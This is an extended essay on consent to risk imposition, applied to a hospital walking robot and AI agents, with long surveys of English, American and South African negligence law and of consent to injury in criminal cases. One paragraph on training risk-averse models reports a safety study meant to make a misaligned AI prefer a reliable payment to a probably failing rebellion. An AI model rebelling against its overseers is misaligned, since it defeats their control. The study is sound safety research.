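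One proposal is that imposing a risk needs consent only if the risk exceeds a threshold, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious injury. Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver is far above that threshold, and driving carefully past a pedestrian is presumably below it. But suppose Shooter aims a revolver with a million chambers, one of them loaded, at Target. The risk is well below the threshold, yet Shooter still should not pull the trigger. Robert Nozick answered that Russian roulette is neither valuable nor an ordinary part of people's lives. That seems right, but it means that the purpose of the activity matters as well as the size of the risk.

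Small risks also add up, even when none is large enough on its own to need consent. A pedestrian who meets 200 drivers a day, each imposing a risk of 1 in 100,000, would have about a 52 per cent chance of at least one serious injury within a year.

*Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* tries to defend the right by distinguishing two ideas of risk, one based on probability and the other on how far an outcome departs from the normal course of events. This helps with the enormous revolver, because the gun is working normally if the one loaded chamber comes up, whereas a careful driver usually hits someone only if something abnormal happens, such as a tyre bursting or a child running out. It is less clear how the distinction applies to machines that make errors at a predictable rate, since a robot that misjudges one doorway in 10,000 may be working as its makers expected.

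A risk threshold alone gives bystanders too little protection. If the risk to the visitor in Ana's corridor falls below it, he has no claim under this rule, even if the hospital could have kept him safe with a strip of tape on the floor.

Sven Ove Hansson proposes a fair exchange of risks in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). People start with a right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, you and I endanger each other by driving, but we both get to work. Shooter fails this test however many chambers the gun has, because Target gains nothing from the game.

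Exchange is a weaker justification for exposing people to danger when they carry more risk than they impose. A woman who has never driven and lives beside a ring road still benefits from roads, which bring her groceries and any ambulance she needs, but it is debatable whether she gets a fair share. The residents who attacked self-driving test cars in Chandler, Arizona, had a similar grievance if the danger was on their streets and most of the benefit went elsewhere, though this did not justify their use of knives. The hospital visitor is in a better position because he may need the robot himself one day, but a courier passing through town has less reason to be content.

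Benefiting from a system isn't consenting to it, either. A man who would give up the benefits of traffic to avoid its dangers can't make that choice. Hansson's test can show that exposing him to those dangers is fair, which may be enough to justify it, but that doesn't mean he agreed to it.

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether a principle can be justified to each affected person individually, so small conveniences to millions cannot together outweigh one person's death. It is difficult to decide whether to consider people's complaints before or after the outcome is known. Suppose a delivery system gives ten million people slightly faster parcels and exposes each of them to a 1 in 10 million chance of being killed by it. Beforehand, each person might reasonably accept the risk, since people cross busy roads for less. But on average the system will kill one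 of them, and a faster parcel is then a poor justification to offer the family.

If the complaint of whoever ends up dead counts in full, almost no useful large-scale activity is permissible, because almost any such activity eventually kills someone. If each person's complaint is instead discounted by the probability that they will be harmed, ordinary life can go on. But discounting has the troubling result that a policy is easier to justify to everyone if nobody finds out who is especially vulnerable. A cheap test might reveal that all the danger falls on people with one heart condition, who would have excellent grounds to object. So anyone who justifies risks in advance should also have to make a reasonable effort to identify such people. With that requirement, discounting is the more plausible approach to everyday risks.

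It also lets the visitor demand more than the other two proposals do. He can ask what the hospital gains by practising in a public corridor and how hard it would be to avoid putting him at risk. If an empty gym is available next door, the hospital can hardly justify the risk to him. A visitor with brittle bones can demand even more because he has more to lose.

Not every small risk therefore requires consent, but consent changes what the exposed person can complain about. Ana can still complain if the hospital is careless. So can the visitor, and because he did not consent, he can also complain that the practice was not worth the danger to him. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) similarly treat consent as one factor in acceptable risk, alongside the affected population and the seriousness and probability of the harm.

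### One choice or one policy

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that under risk it matters a great deal whether a choice is made for one occasion or for many. Most drivers face a life-and-death choice on the road once, if ever, while the designer of a self-driving car may settle the same choice for 100,000 occasions. If a machine cannot bear moral responsibility itself, it acts as a proxy for somebody, and it is often unclear whether that is the individual user or the designers and regulators who control thousands of machines. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem.

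Suppose an automated rescue centre can send its team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. A risk-neutral machine considers only expected value, so it always chooses the second, where the expected number of lives saved is 1.5 rather than 1. Many thoughtful people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma finds that choice neither irrational nor immoral.

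A designer might instead have to choose one policy in advance for 100 such cases. The cautious policy saves 100 people. The riskier one saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100, so insisting on the cautious policy looks unreasonable. This is consistent with a rescuer choosing caution in a single case, because the rescuer and the designer face different decisions.

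Thoma's other case is closer to ordinary risk imposition. A self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. Staying in lane has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing that person, while changing lanes has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a crash that kills both people in another car. Thoma suggests that many human drivers would stay in lane to avoid any risk of killing two people. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. The chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 is about 0.7 per cent.

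Thoma does not choose between the two sides. Reasonable people differ about risk, so it is somewhat high-handed for a company to impose one attitude on all its customers, who must then live with what their machines did. Yet a designer who copies the users' caution will almost certainly cause more deaths, and cannot ignore that. The two sides also cannot easily share responsibility, since each might have to answer for a choice that made sense only from the other's position. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of thirty experts that found a related difficulty in practice: many different parties supply the parts of an AI agent, and legal systems and cultures differ on what risk is acceptable.

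In the lane case, all three people in danger are bystanders, since the car's own passenger is safe either way. The pedestrian at the roadside faces a 0.3 per cent chance of death if the car stays in lane, while each person in the other car faces a 0.1 per cent chance if it moves over. A driver who stays in lane out of horror at killing two people therefore exposes the pedestrian to three times the risk that either of them would have faced. If the choice has to be justifiable to each person, the car should change lanes even if this happens only once. It is not obvious why the user's attitude to risk, which has authority over the user's own safety, should have much authority over a stranger's.

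### Ten thousand sessions

Ana's robot raises the same problem with people who did agree. The expected 50 falls in 10,000 sessions is an average. If the sessions are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.005 × 0.995), or about 7, so the total will probably be between 36 and 64. The chance of no falls at all is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, about 2 in 10²². If at least some of the falls cause injuries, the manufacturer effectively knows that its robot will injure people.

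As far as the patients' exposure goes, the 10,000 separate acceptances probably justify the 50 falls. Although someone is certain to fall, no particular patient is. A complaint about exposure has to belong to a particular person, and everyone who falls will have accepted the chance of falling, since there is no additional patient who suffers all 50 falls without having agreed to them.

The patients' acceptance of the risk does much less to justify the design. Suppose a £15,000 change to the software would cut the risk of a fall from 1 in 200 (0.5 per cent) to 0.3 per cent. For a single session, that would be an absurd amount to spend, equivalent to £7.5 million for each fall prevented. Over 10,000 sessions, the change would prevent about 20 falls at £750 each, and leaving it out would be indefensible. Each patient may have accepted the same risk in both cases, but it is reasonable to expect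 more care in the second, and Ana never gave up her claim to reasonable care.

The manufacturer also learns things that no patient could know. If the first 3,000 sessions show that falls cluster at doorways, the manufacturer can't use patients' consent to a 1 in 200 risk as a reason to change nothing. Reasonable care now includes reducing the risk of falls at doorways.

The patients can accept danger only for themselves. The hospital has 10,000 signatures from patients but none from passers-by. If the robot knocks over a passer-by in 1 session out of 2,000, the programme will injure about five passers-by on average, and the chance that it injures at least one is over 99 per cent.

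So the answer to Thoma's problem may differ between parts of the same machine. If a setting affects only Ana, such as how fast the robot walks with her in an empty gym, there is good reason to judge it as her choice and let her be as cautious as she likes. The chance of hitting other people, and any safety feature that must be the same for everyone, are better judged as a policy.

### The risk attitudes of AI agents

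Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, apply a similar division to AI agents that act for their users with little supervision. In their example, Nate and Kate both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a dull one, and both think they have a 50 per cent chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. Nate takes that chance, while Kate books the dull one. An assistant with information only about their tastes and the odds could not work out which option to choose for each of them.

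Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models. A *proxy agent* copies its user's attitude to risk, and an *off-the-shelf tool* has an attitude that its developer fixes or tightly limits. Most people are somewhat risk-averse in most situations, so a risk-neutral agent would often be a poor proxy. But Clatterbuck and colleagues also warn that agents matched to reckless users may endanger others, as in the lane problem. Kate's willingness to risk her own dinner doesn't permit her agent to risk another diner's.

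*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates how dangerous a model rates a situation from how it then acts, since a model could act recklessly either because it missed the danger or despite detecting it. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured how models act by offering them a gamble or a sure amount and finding the amount at which they switched. With an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, worth 10 on average, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 switched at about 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5, which is risk-neutral on the test's scale. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are increasingly just calculating the expected value. Older models also moved towards neutrality when the format made that calculation easier.

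The study then varied who received the tokens. Five of the nine models treated recipients differently, and all five were at least as cautious for a person as for anyone else. Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.1 tokens when playing for itself and 8.0 when playing for a human, and Kimi K3 switched at 9.6 and 7.8. The other four, including GPT-5.6, made no meaningful distinction. A model that makes no distinction would serve Kate badly, although by Thoma's argument it might suit a designer setting one policy for thousands of cases.

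In one scenario from Mikaelson and colleagues, a pension manager chooses between a safe fund and one with an even chance of returning 12 or 2 per cent a year. Claude Opus 5 declined the gamble in one response, partly on behalf of "beneficiaries who did not consent to it". Lack of consent is the right sort of reason to decline, but the researchers caution that a model's explanation may not give the real reason for its choice. All their gambles also had even odds, whereas the danger to bystanders is usually a small chance of grave injury.

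Developers can change an agent's attitude to risk. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on a written description of a cautious character. The target was the utility function u(x) = −e^(−0.01x), where x is in dollars. An agent with this function values an even chance of $100 or nothing at −100 ln(0.5e⁻¹ + 0.5), or about $38, although the average payout is $50. The aim was to make a misaligned AI prefer a modest, reliable payment to a rebellion that would probably fail, not to protect bystanders. The training worked best on the two Gemma models, where the caution carried over strongly from money to computing time. It carried over more weakly to decisions about saving lives and about a user's money, where someone other than the agent would bear the loss.

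## What accepted danger excuses in negligence law

A company that judges a risk sensibly and explains it to everyone who will run it can still be sued, usually for negligence, when one of them gets hurt. The injured person, or claimant, must show that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care and caused the injury by breaching it. Even a careless defendant can sometimes argue in its defence that the claimant knew of the danger and accepted it. English lawyers call this defence *volenti*, after the maxim about willing people, and Americans call it assumption of risk. Traditionally, if the defence succeeds, the claimant gets nothing.

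Dorfman points out that everyone who travels by road accepts some danger from other people's careful driving, but nobody has a duty in negligence to avoid creating reasonable risks. The defence that the claimant accepted the risk therefore matters only to defendants who created an unreasonable risk, and the dispute is over whether the claimant accepted that risk.

### What the defendant must show

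The claimant must have known of the particular danger that caused the injury. In *Reflections on Assumption of Risk*, Simons discusses *Meistrich v. Casino Arena Attractions*, a 1959 New Jersey case in which a rink had prepared its ice badly and left it too slippery for an average skater. The claimant noticed this, kept skating and fell. If he had failed to notice the danger when he should have, he would have been careless of his own safety, which lawyers call contributory negligence, but he would not have accepted the danger.

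South African courts distinguish knowing of a danger from appreciating it. Scott (2022) traces their test to a 1904 judgment, which required full knowledge of the extent of the risk, appreciation of its scope, and subjective consent. For example, a tourist may know that a river has a strong current without appreciating that it can carry off a good swimmer.

The person must also accept the danger freely. Atiyah's *Causation, Contributory Negligence and Volenti Non Fit Injuria* describes a dustman whose employer, a local council, sent him out over his protest with a horse that both knew to be dangerous. The English Court of Appeal held in 1944 that a man is truly willing only if he can choose freely, which requires "the absence from his mind of any feeling of constraint", a test that few employees under orders could meet.

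Some judges also require the claimant to have agreed to give up the legal claim. Dorfman quotes Lord Denning, who held in *Nettleship v Weston* (1971) that nothing would do "short of an agreement to waive any claim for negligence", although the agreement could be implied. Mondaq's *So, you are running late for work and the only taxi that stops* gives a similar rule for South Africa, where the claimant must have assumed the legal risk as well as the physical one. The traditional American rule was much easier on defendants, because a claimant could lose simply by choosing to face the danger, without ever communicating with the person who created it.

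Courts disagree about whether the claimant must have accepted the chance of injury, the defendant's carelessness or the loss of the right to sue. People often accept the chance of injury without thinking about the other two.

### Knowing of a danger and accepting it

The leading English case on this distinction is *Smith v Baker* (1891). Smith held a drill while two other men hammered it. E-Law Resources' *Smith v Baker & Sons* recounts that another crew nearby was loading stones into a steam crane, which swung them over his head. He complained that this was dangerous but kept working, and a stone fell and hit him. The jury found for Smith. The Court of Appeal reversed the verdict because he had known of the danger and stayed, but the House of Lords reversed that decision. According to Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *Smith v Charles Baker & Sons*, the Lords held that continuing to work despite knowing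 of a danger does not by itself bar a claim, and that whether a worker assented to the danger is a question of fact.

American workers fared worse. In *Lamson v. American Axe & Tool Co.* (1900), an employee in Massachusetts warned his employer that a rack of hatchets was defective. The employer told him to use the racks or leave. He stayed, a hatchet fell on him, and he lost his case. Lamson had done much the same thing as Smith, and the court's reading of his conduct seems perverse. A worker's complaint proves that he knows about the danger, but it is also the best available evidence that he does not accept it.

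The Lords left the defence in place, and in 1964 it defeated a claim in *Imperial Chemical Industries Ltd v Shatwell*. The brothers George and James Shatwell were experienced shotfirers, who set off explosives in a quarry. According to Atiyah, they had to test a circuit of detonators, and both the safety regulations and their employer, ICI, required them to take shelter first. ICI had arranged a lecture about the danger and had severely disciplined a shotfirer who ignored it. A colleague had gone to fetch wires that would let them test from a safe distance, and would have been back within minutes. George suggested not waiting, and James agreed. A detonator exploded and injured them both.

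George sued ICI as the employer responsible for James's share of the blame. The lower courts gave him half his damages, but the House of Lords gave him nothing. Smith's employer had put him in danger, whereas ICI had done everything it should, and George had proposed the careless act himself. Lord Pearce said that consent does not count if it comes from social or economic pressure, or from mere habit. But no one had pressed George to hurry, and ICI had arranged the men's pay so that they gained nothing by taking short cuts.

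Atiyah thinks the vital fact is that George agreed to the very act he later sued over. He contrasts this with *Dann v Hamilton* (1939), in which a passenger accepted a lift from a driver who had been drinking. She accepted circumstances that made careless driving more likely, but she did not agree to any particular careless act. Atiyah admits that the line may be somewhat arbitrary, but it is still useful because a court that finds no agreement to the careless act itself should want very strong evidence before it infers one.

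He also suspects that arithmetic influenced the Lords' decision to award George nothing. If they had divided responsibility between the brothers, the two shares would have had to add up to 100 per cent, so if one brother recovered only 20 per cent of his loss, the other would have recovered 80. Assuming equal injuries, two men who had blown themselves up together would collect one man's full damages between them, which Lord Pearce thought offensive to common sense.

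A South African trial court made a finer distinction in *Vorster v Santam* (1972). Two drivers raced down a country road, each with a passenger. Vorster, one of the passengers, had bet 10 rand on the race. His driver tried to overtake as the other car slowed for a bend. The cars touched, and Vorster's left the road at about 70 miles an hour and overturned. The court held that he had accepted the mechanical hazards, over which the drivers had no reasonable or immediate control, but not the drivers' negligence. Since negligence had caused the crash, the defence failed. The court also held that Vorster was "in it" with the drivers and equally to blame, so he recovered two thirds of his damages, a third from each defendant.

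The court was right to ask which dangers the man had accepted instead of whether he had accepted "the danger", and a sensible first question is whether anyone in the car could control each one. No one could have done much about a snapped axle during the race, while the driver could have stayed behind the other car until after the bend. Still, it is hard to believe that a man who bets on a road race accepts the danger of a snapped axle more readily than that of a rash attempt to overtake. The insurer, Santam, appealed, and Scott describes a later court applying the appeal judgment, so the trial ruling illustrates the method better than it illustrates South African law.

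In sport, English courts have tended to adjust the duty of care. The claimant in *Wooldridge v Sumner* was a photographer with little experience of horses who was sitting inside the ring at a horse show. According to E-Law Resources, a horse galloped towards his bench, and he took fright and tried to pull the woman beside him off it. He ended up in the horse's path, and it knocked him down. The Court of Appeal found for the horse's owner in 1962. Lord Justice Diplock considered volenti irrelevant because it requires "consent to the lack of reasonable care that may produce that risk", which the photographer had not given. The photographer lost because spectators take the risk of a competitor's errors of judgment and lack of skill, up to the point of reckless disregard for their safety. A rider trying to win has to decide quickly, and the court took account of this "agony of the moment" in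 deciding what reasonable care required.

Payne (1957), in *Assumption of Risk and Negligence*, had already argued that courts should treat all accepted danger in this way. Reasonable care depends on the circumstances, including what the claimant agreed to. A golf club with a tee too close to a road may be negligent towards a passing pedestrian but not towards a golfer crossing to the next hole. On this view, asking whether the golfer accepted the risk is another way of asking whether the club was careless towards him.

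Payne also thought that courts should ask whether the defendant *reasonably believed* that the claimant accepted the danger, and that they often did so already. In 1951 the Court of Appeal held that a six-year-old, whose father had taken him to an ice-hockey match, must be deemed to have consented to the risk of being hit by the puck. This makes more sense as a finding that the arena had taken enough care than as a finding about the boy's mind, which would be ridiculous.

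### Express, primary and secondary assumption of risk

American courts use one phrase, "assumption of risk", for several different situations, and *Reflections on Assumption of Risk* sorts them out.

*Express* assumption of risk is a contract in which the claimant releases the defendant from liability. This waiver can cover dangers the claimant knew nothing about, so a member who signs a health club's release may lose a claim over a hazard she had never heard of. Courts are less willing to enforce such releases when the defendant provides a service of public interest, such as medical care, or acted recklessly.

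*Primary* assumption of risk means that the defendant had no duty to prevent the danger, or met whatever duty there was. On one explanation, *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co.* (1929) is an example. Murphy broke his kneecap on the Flopper, a moving belt at Coney Island on which people tried, and often failed, to stay upright. Judge Cardozo overturned his award, remarking that "the timorous may stay at home". (Simons later found Cardozo's account of the ride somewhat misleading. The belt was only sixteen inches wide and moved at almost seven miles an hour.) The reasoning behind this explanation is that a slow and steady Flopper would have been safer, but nobody would have paid to ride it.

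In the more recent case of *Griffin v. The Haunted Hotel*, Griffin bought a ticket for the Haunted Trail, an outdoor Halloween attraction in which actors leap out with prop weapons and often chase people who run. Ehrlich (2016), in *Appellate Reports and Cases in Brief*, notes that staff gave visitors an orientation beforehand. Griffin passed what he took to be the exit and was talking with friends about how much fun they had had when an actor came at him with a petrol-driven chainsaw that had no chain. He ran and fell, and later sued. The California Court of Appeal (2015) applied the rule that an operator has no duty to protect people against risks inherent in a recreational activity. It held, in a passage that Justia reproduces, that the risk of a visitor getting scared, running and falling is inherent in a haunted house.

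Griffin thought the show was over, so he could have argued that he did not knowingly face this particular scare. That argument might have helped him under a test of what he personally knew, but it could not help him here because courts applying the primary doctrine look at the activity as a whole, not at one participant's state of mind. For the same reason, a newcomer to hockey who does not know that pucks fly into the stands can lose a case just as a lifelong fan can.

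*Secondary* assumption of risk applies when the defendant was negligent and the claimant knew it but went ahead anyway. Simons gives the example of a malfunctioning "Superflopper" that runs at twice its intended speed, which customers see and understand before stepping on. Such cases were central to the traditional defence, but American courts mostly no longer accept it in them.

| Situation | If the claimant acted reasonably | If the claimant acted unreasonably |
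|---|---|---|
| Express: a valid contract releases the defendant | Recovers nothing | Recovers nothing |
| Primary: no duty, or no breach of one | Recovers nothing | Recovers nothing |
| Secondary, under the traditional rule | Recovers nothing | Recovers nothing |
| Secondary, after merger into comparative fault | Recovers in full | Recovers in part |

The change came with comparative fault, under which a court reduces a careless claimant's damages instead of denying them. If a jury finds a skater one quarter to blame for a $40,000 injury, he gets $30,000. When contributory negligence still defeated a claim, it hardly mattered whether a court called a claimant careless or willing, because he lost either way. Once careless claimants could recover something, it looked odd that a skater who foolishly overlooked bad ice got part of his damages while an expert who noticed the ice and sensibly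 judged he could manage it got nothing.

The old rule looked even worse when applied to rescuers. A Florida court gave the example of a landlord who negligently lets a building become highly flammable. A tenant comes home to find it on fire with his child inside, runs in and is burned. He knew the danger and chose to face it, so a strict version of the doctrine would deny him any damages. Some courts avoided this result by calling such choices involuntary. Simons thinks this is intellectually dishonest, since a parent who runs into a fire has usually decided to do so. Courts that merged the doctrine into comparative fault could find that the tenant acted reasonably and award him full damages. The American Law Institute, whose restatements of the law many courts follow, adopted this approach in 2000.

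### Whether the doctrine should survive

Dorfman thinks that abolition goes too far, and he answers two objections to keeping the doctrine.

One objection to the defence of accepted risk is that it is redundant. Courts already ask whether the defendant had a duty and whether the claimant was careless, and critics say that talk of accepted risk hides the real reasons for a decision behind the claimant's supposed choice. Dorfman replies with the example of a marathon whose organisers negligently go ahead despite a forecast heatwave. Two ordinary runners collapse. One felt the heat but gave it no thought, and the other was too excited to notice it. Both have a claim, perhaps a reduced one. A third runner, an Olympic marathoner, knows exactly how dangerous the heat is and runs anyway. Dorfman holds that she cannot complain, whether her reasons are sensible or foolish. The organisers treated all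 three runners alike, and the third may have been no more careless than the others, so her choice, rather than the organisers' duty or her own carelessness, explains why her claim should fail.

The other is the objection raised earlier on behalf of the arm-wrestler, that accepting a danger does not release the person who created it. Dorfman replies that this overlooks how a negligence claim works, because someone who knowingly puts up with another person's disregard of a duty of care gives up the right to that care, so there is no breach to sue over.

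This reply assumes that putting up with carelessness releases the careless person, which the critics deny. Workers like Smith, who put up with the crane, would then lose. To avoid that result, Dorfman adds a condition of fairness, under which a choice shifts responsibility to the person who makes it only if the alternatives were decent. Earning a living is close to a necessity, so an employee who is told to use the racks or leave has not taken over the risk, although one who could easily find another job might have. Skydivers have a decent alternative because they can stay at home. Dorfman makes an exception for people who seek out a danger for its own sake, and they have no complaint whatever their circumstances.

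The condition of fairness is an improvement, but it doesn't help the skater in *Meistrich*. Nobody has to skate, so he probably loses on Dorfman's account. *Reflections on Assumption of Risk* explains why he shouldn't. The skater chose to skate on bad ice rather than go home, but the rink had a duty to offer him a third option, good ice, which he would surely have preferred to both. So we can't infer from his choice whether he minded the rink's carelessness.

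Simons would therefore keep the defence only against claimants who fully prefer the danger, even to the careful alternative, and those who insist on a relationship that the defendant was free to refuse. A customer who sees the Superflopper throwing people about, and gets on because it looks like even more fun, fully prefers the danger. A stranded motorist who begs a drunk driver for a lift would rather the driver were sober. The defence still applies to him because he insists on a lift that the driver could have refused and that is mainly for his own benefit. On this approach, the Olympic marathoner has no claim if she wanted to test herself in extreme heat, but she keeps it if she would have been happier with a cooler day.

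Simons calls it a close question whether courts should formally adopt even this narrow defence. It is hard to prove what someone would have chosen if the defendant had been careful, and judges might gradually broaden the rule until it resembled the old one. These are good reasons for courts to hesitate, but the test is a better guide to conduct than the traditional one because it focuses on what a person who goes ahead despite the danger actually wants.

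### The duties that remain

For anyone who builds or runs a robot, accepted danger excuses rather little. It removes the duty to withhold the activity, and usually the duty to eliminate dangers that the activity cannot do without, but it doesn't permit the operator to add to them. Haight Brown & Bonesteel's *BOO! Running From Chainsaw Wielding Actor then Falling is an Inherent Risk* reports that the court in Griffin's case also found no evidence that the operator had been reckless or had unreasonably increased the inherent risks. The Haunted Hotel could send a man with a chainsaw after its customers, but it probably could not have stretched a rope across their path. Similarly, the Flopper's owner could tip people over but still had to provide adequate padding for them to land on.

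A warning does not always satisfy the duty either. Simons quotes the American rule for products, under which a manufacturer that can reasonably design out a danger must generally do so instead of warning about it.

Acceptance also covers only what the person knew when she gave it. If a patient agrees at nine o'clock to practise walking with a robot and one of its wheels starts to stick at twenty past, she has not accepted the risk from the wheel. A robot that detects the fault should stop safely or get help. If it only announces the fault and she keeps walking, that is little evidence of acceptance, since a patient halfway down a corridor with her weight on the machine cannot safely walk away from it. Designers should be wary of software that records continued use as acceptance, which is the mistake the Court of Appeal made about Smith.

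Designers of walking robots also cannot rely on the lenient standard applied to the rider of Work of Art at the horse show. The rider was trying to win, and everyone at the ringside knew it. A walking robot's purpose is to steady the patient, so there is no competing aim to justify the same leniency.

Payne's point about reasonable belief gives operators some relief. He cites a New York court ruling that a hockey rink need not ask each customer whether he had seen a game, because it could assume that people understood the danger from pucks. But operators can assume such understanding only for dangers that are common knowledge, and hardly anyone who comes to a hospital knows how a walking robot fails.

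### Ana falls because the robot was careless

In case (b), Ana has a good claim. Suppose a wheel had been sticking for a week, the hospital skipped the maintenance check, and the wheel jammed and brought her down. The hospital was the careless party, even if it is natural to call the robot careless. Ana knew that about 1 session in 200 ended in a fall, but she did not know about the wheel, so volenti fails at the first requirement. The hospital cannot rely on the primary doctrine either, because skipped maintenance is not an inherent part of learning to walk.

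Knowing that other people may be careless does not give them permission to be. Drivers know that bad driving causes many crashes, and they still sue bad drivers. So even if some of the falls behind the "1 in 200" figure came from bad maintenance, the hospital could not use the figure to show that Ana accepted bad maintenance. The American scholar William Prosser made a similar point about a pedestrian who walks carelessly into a stream of speeding cars. Rather than agreeing that the drivers need not look out for him, the pedestrian "is insisting that they shall".

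Ana's position is weaker if she noticed the faulty wheel and carried on. An American court that still applied the traditional rule might award her nothing if she could easily have stopped. Under comparative fault, she would recover in full if carrying on was reasonable, and in part if it was not. On Simons's test, she keeps her claim because she would have preferred a wheel that worked.

Even if Ana had begged the therapist to let her finish the session, she would probably not lose her case. Simons notes that even a doctor who is free to turn a patient away may not make treatment conditional on the patient accepting negligent care, and the same should apply to a hospital with a robot. Ana would clearly have no complaint only if she had wanted the wheel to stick, perhaps as a harder test of her balance.

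## Agreeing to deliberate injury, and where the limits lie

Some people consent to harm itself, not just to a risk of it. A man who pays for a tattoo wants a needle to pierce his skin thousands of times, and a patient with a diseased leg may want a surgeon to cut it off. People who consent to an injury usually cannot sue afterwards. Whether the person who injured them committed a crime is a separate question, because the state prosecutes crimes.

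In the English case *R v Coney* (1882), which concerned an illegal prize-fight, Mr Justice Hawkins said that a man may give up his own right to sue but "cannot compromise the public interests". American law is usually similar. The state can prosecute people who agree to fight, while most civil courts refuse to award either of them damages. These results are consistent because each fighter released the other from a duty owed to him, but could not remove any reasons of its own that the state may have for forbidding the fight.

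### Brown and the list of exceptions

The leading English authority on those reasons is the House of Lords' decision in *Regina -v- Brown (Anthony)* (1993), usually known as *R v Brown*. A group of men had hurt one another in private for sexual pleasure, causing no permanent injuries. The police learned of this from videos the men had made. The men pleaded guilty after the trial judge ruled that consent was no defence, and then appealed. They lost by three votes to two.

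Under the majority's rule, consent is a defence to a minor assault but generally not to "actual bodily harm", which means any injury that interferes with someone's health or comfort and is more than "merely transient and trifling". This threshold is low enough that, in an earlier case, a bleeding nose and a bruised face from two youths' fist fight to settle an argument met it. When an injury is that serious, the person who causes it needs a good reason of a kind the courts recognise. Lord Templeman listed surgery, ritual circumcision, tattooing, ear-piercing and violent sports, including boxing.

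It is hard to find one principle behind this list. Lord Mustill, who dissented, thought that consent could not by itself explain why surgery is lawful, since surgeons cut far more deeply than consent could otherwise excuse, so he put proper medical treatment in its own category. He found boxing harder to explain, because each boxer tries to win by injuring the other's brain badly enough to knock him out. He concluded that boxing is lawful because society chooses to tolerate it.

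The Court of Appeal came closest to a general explanation of the exceptions in *BM, R v* (2018). BM, a registered tattooist in Wolverhampton, had also removed one customer's ear and another's nipple and split a third customer's tongue, all without anaesthetic. The prosecution accepted that all three had agreed. The judges found that almost all the exceptions cover activities that either benefit society, as sport does, or would seem unreasonable to make a crime, as with ear piercing. They held that BM's operations fitted neither category and were medical procedures done without a medical reason.

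The second feature comes close to making an activity lawful if people think it should be. The judges more or less admitted this, and said Parliament is better placed than a criminal court to add new exceptions.

Courts have become stricter since *R v Wilson* (1996). In that case, a man had branded his initials on his wife with a hot knife because she wanted his name on her body and he did not know how to tattoo. The judges quashed his conviction because they saw no logical difference between the branding and a tattoo. In *Martin Hobday v R* (2025), the Court of Appeal found that decision hard to justify and rejected the idea that marriage makes such an act lawful. Hobday had used a Stanley knife to finish carving his initial into a teenager's skin at her request. The court upheld his conviction but left open how the rule applies to someone who causes such harm recklessly rather than intentionally.

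### A late tackle

Football players are in the same position as the arm-wrestler. They agree to deliberate contact and accept that it may injure them. As Lord Mustill explained in *Brown*, a rugby player agrees to painful tackles and accepts the risk that one will cause serious injury by accident, but does not give opponents permission to cause such injury on purpose.

In *Regina v Barnes* (2004), the Court of Appeal applied this idea to a foul. According to 5RB's *R v Barnes*, an amateur footballer seriously injured an opponent's leg while attempting a sliding tackle. A jury convicted him of inflicting grievous bodily harm, meaning really serious injury. His appeal succeeded because the trial judge had not told the jury how to work out which acts players consent to, according to lawprof.co's *R v Barnes*. The test is whether the conduct went beyond the risk a player could reasonably be expected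 to accept.

Players consent to some fouls, even though fouls break the rules, because they know that opponents will sometimes tackle late. A document from Edge Hill University quotes the court as reserving prosecution for conduct "sufficiently grave to be properly categorised as criminal". A punch thrown while the ball is at the other end of the pitch would presumably qualify.

### Running a risk of infection

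The Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v Dica* (2004) best separates an act, its risk and the resulting harm. Mohammed Dica knew he had HIV when he had unprotected sex with two women, and both contracted the virus. He said he had told them about it, which they denied. The prosecution alleged only that he was reckless, not that he meant to infect them. Relying on *Brown*, the trial judge ruled that it did not matter what the women had known, because nobody could consent to such serious harm. The jury convicted Dica, and he received eight years in prison.

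The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial. It held that the women's agreement to sex did not automatically mean agreement to a risk of infection, and it rejected *R v Clarence* (1888) so far as that decision suggested otherwise. Dica had a defence if the women had in fact consented to the risk, but if he had set out to infect them, even their express agreement to catch the virus would not have given him one.

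The judges gave the example of a Roman Catholic couple, one of whom has HIV, who do not use condoms for reasons of conscience. Both know the danger and are prepared to run "the risk - not the certainty" of infection. The judges also mentioned parents who kiss a child with a serious contagious illness. The judges thought that prosecuting people for such choices would be impractical and would intrude on private life in a way that only Parliament could authorise.

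These are good reasons not to punish the couple, but the men in *Brown* could have appealed to privacy and autonomy too. The court needed a further reason to treat the cases differently, and it relied on the participants' intentions. The men in *Brown* meant to cause the injuries, while the couple want to be together and hope that the virus does not spread.

A year later, in *R v Konzani (Feston)* (2005), the Court of Appeal considered what consenting to a risk requires. Feston Konzani also knew that he had HIV and told none of the three complainants, all of whom contracted it. His barrister argued that by agreeing to unprotected sex they had accepted all its risks. One complainant, a woman of 27, agreed in cross-examination that she had run the risk of catching an infection, including HIV. But she had not thought about it at the time, because she trusted him. Another had joked that she hoped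 he had no disease, and he had replied, "Don't be stupid".

The jury found that none of the complainants had consented to the risk, and Konzani's appeal failed. According to *Konzani, Regina v*, a woman "cannot give an informed consent to something of which she is ignorant".

Weait, in *Knowledge, Autonomy and Consent*, calls the court's reasoning faulty. The reasoning depends on a distinction between running a risk, which some of the women knew they were doing, and consenting to it. Weait thinks that someone who agrees to unprotected sex with a partner whose HIV status is uncertain arguably consents to the risk. Weait also fears that the judgment encourages people to leave their health to their partners, when everyone should help stop the virus spreading.

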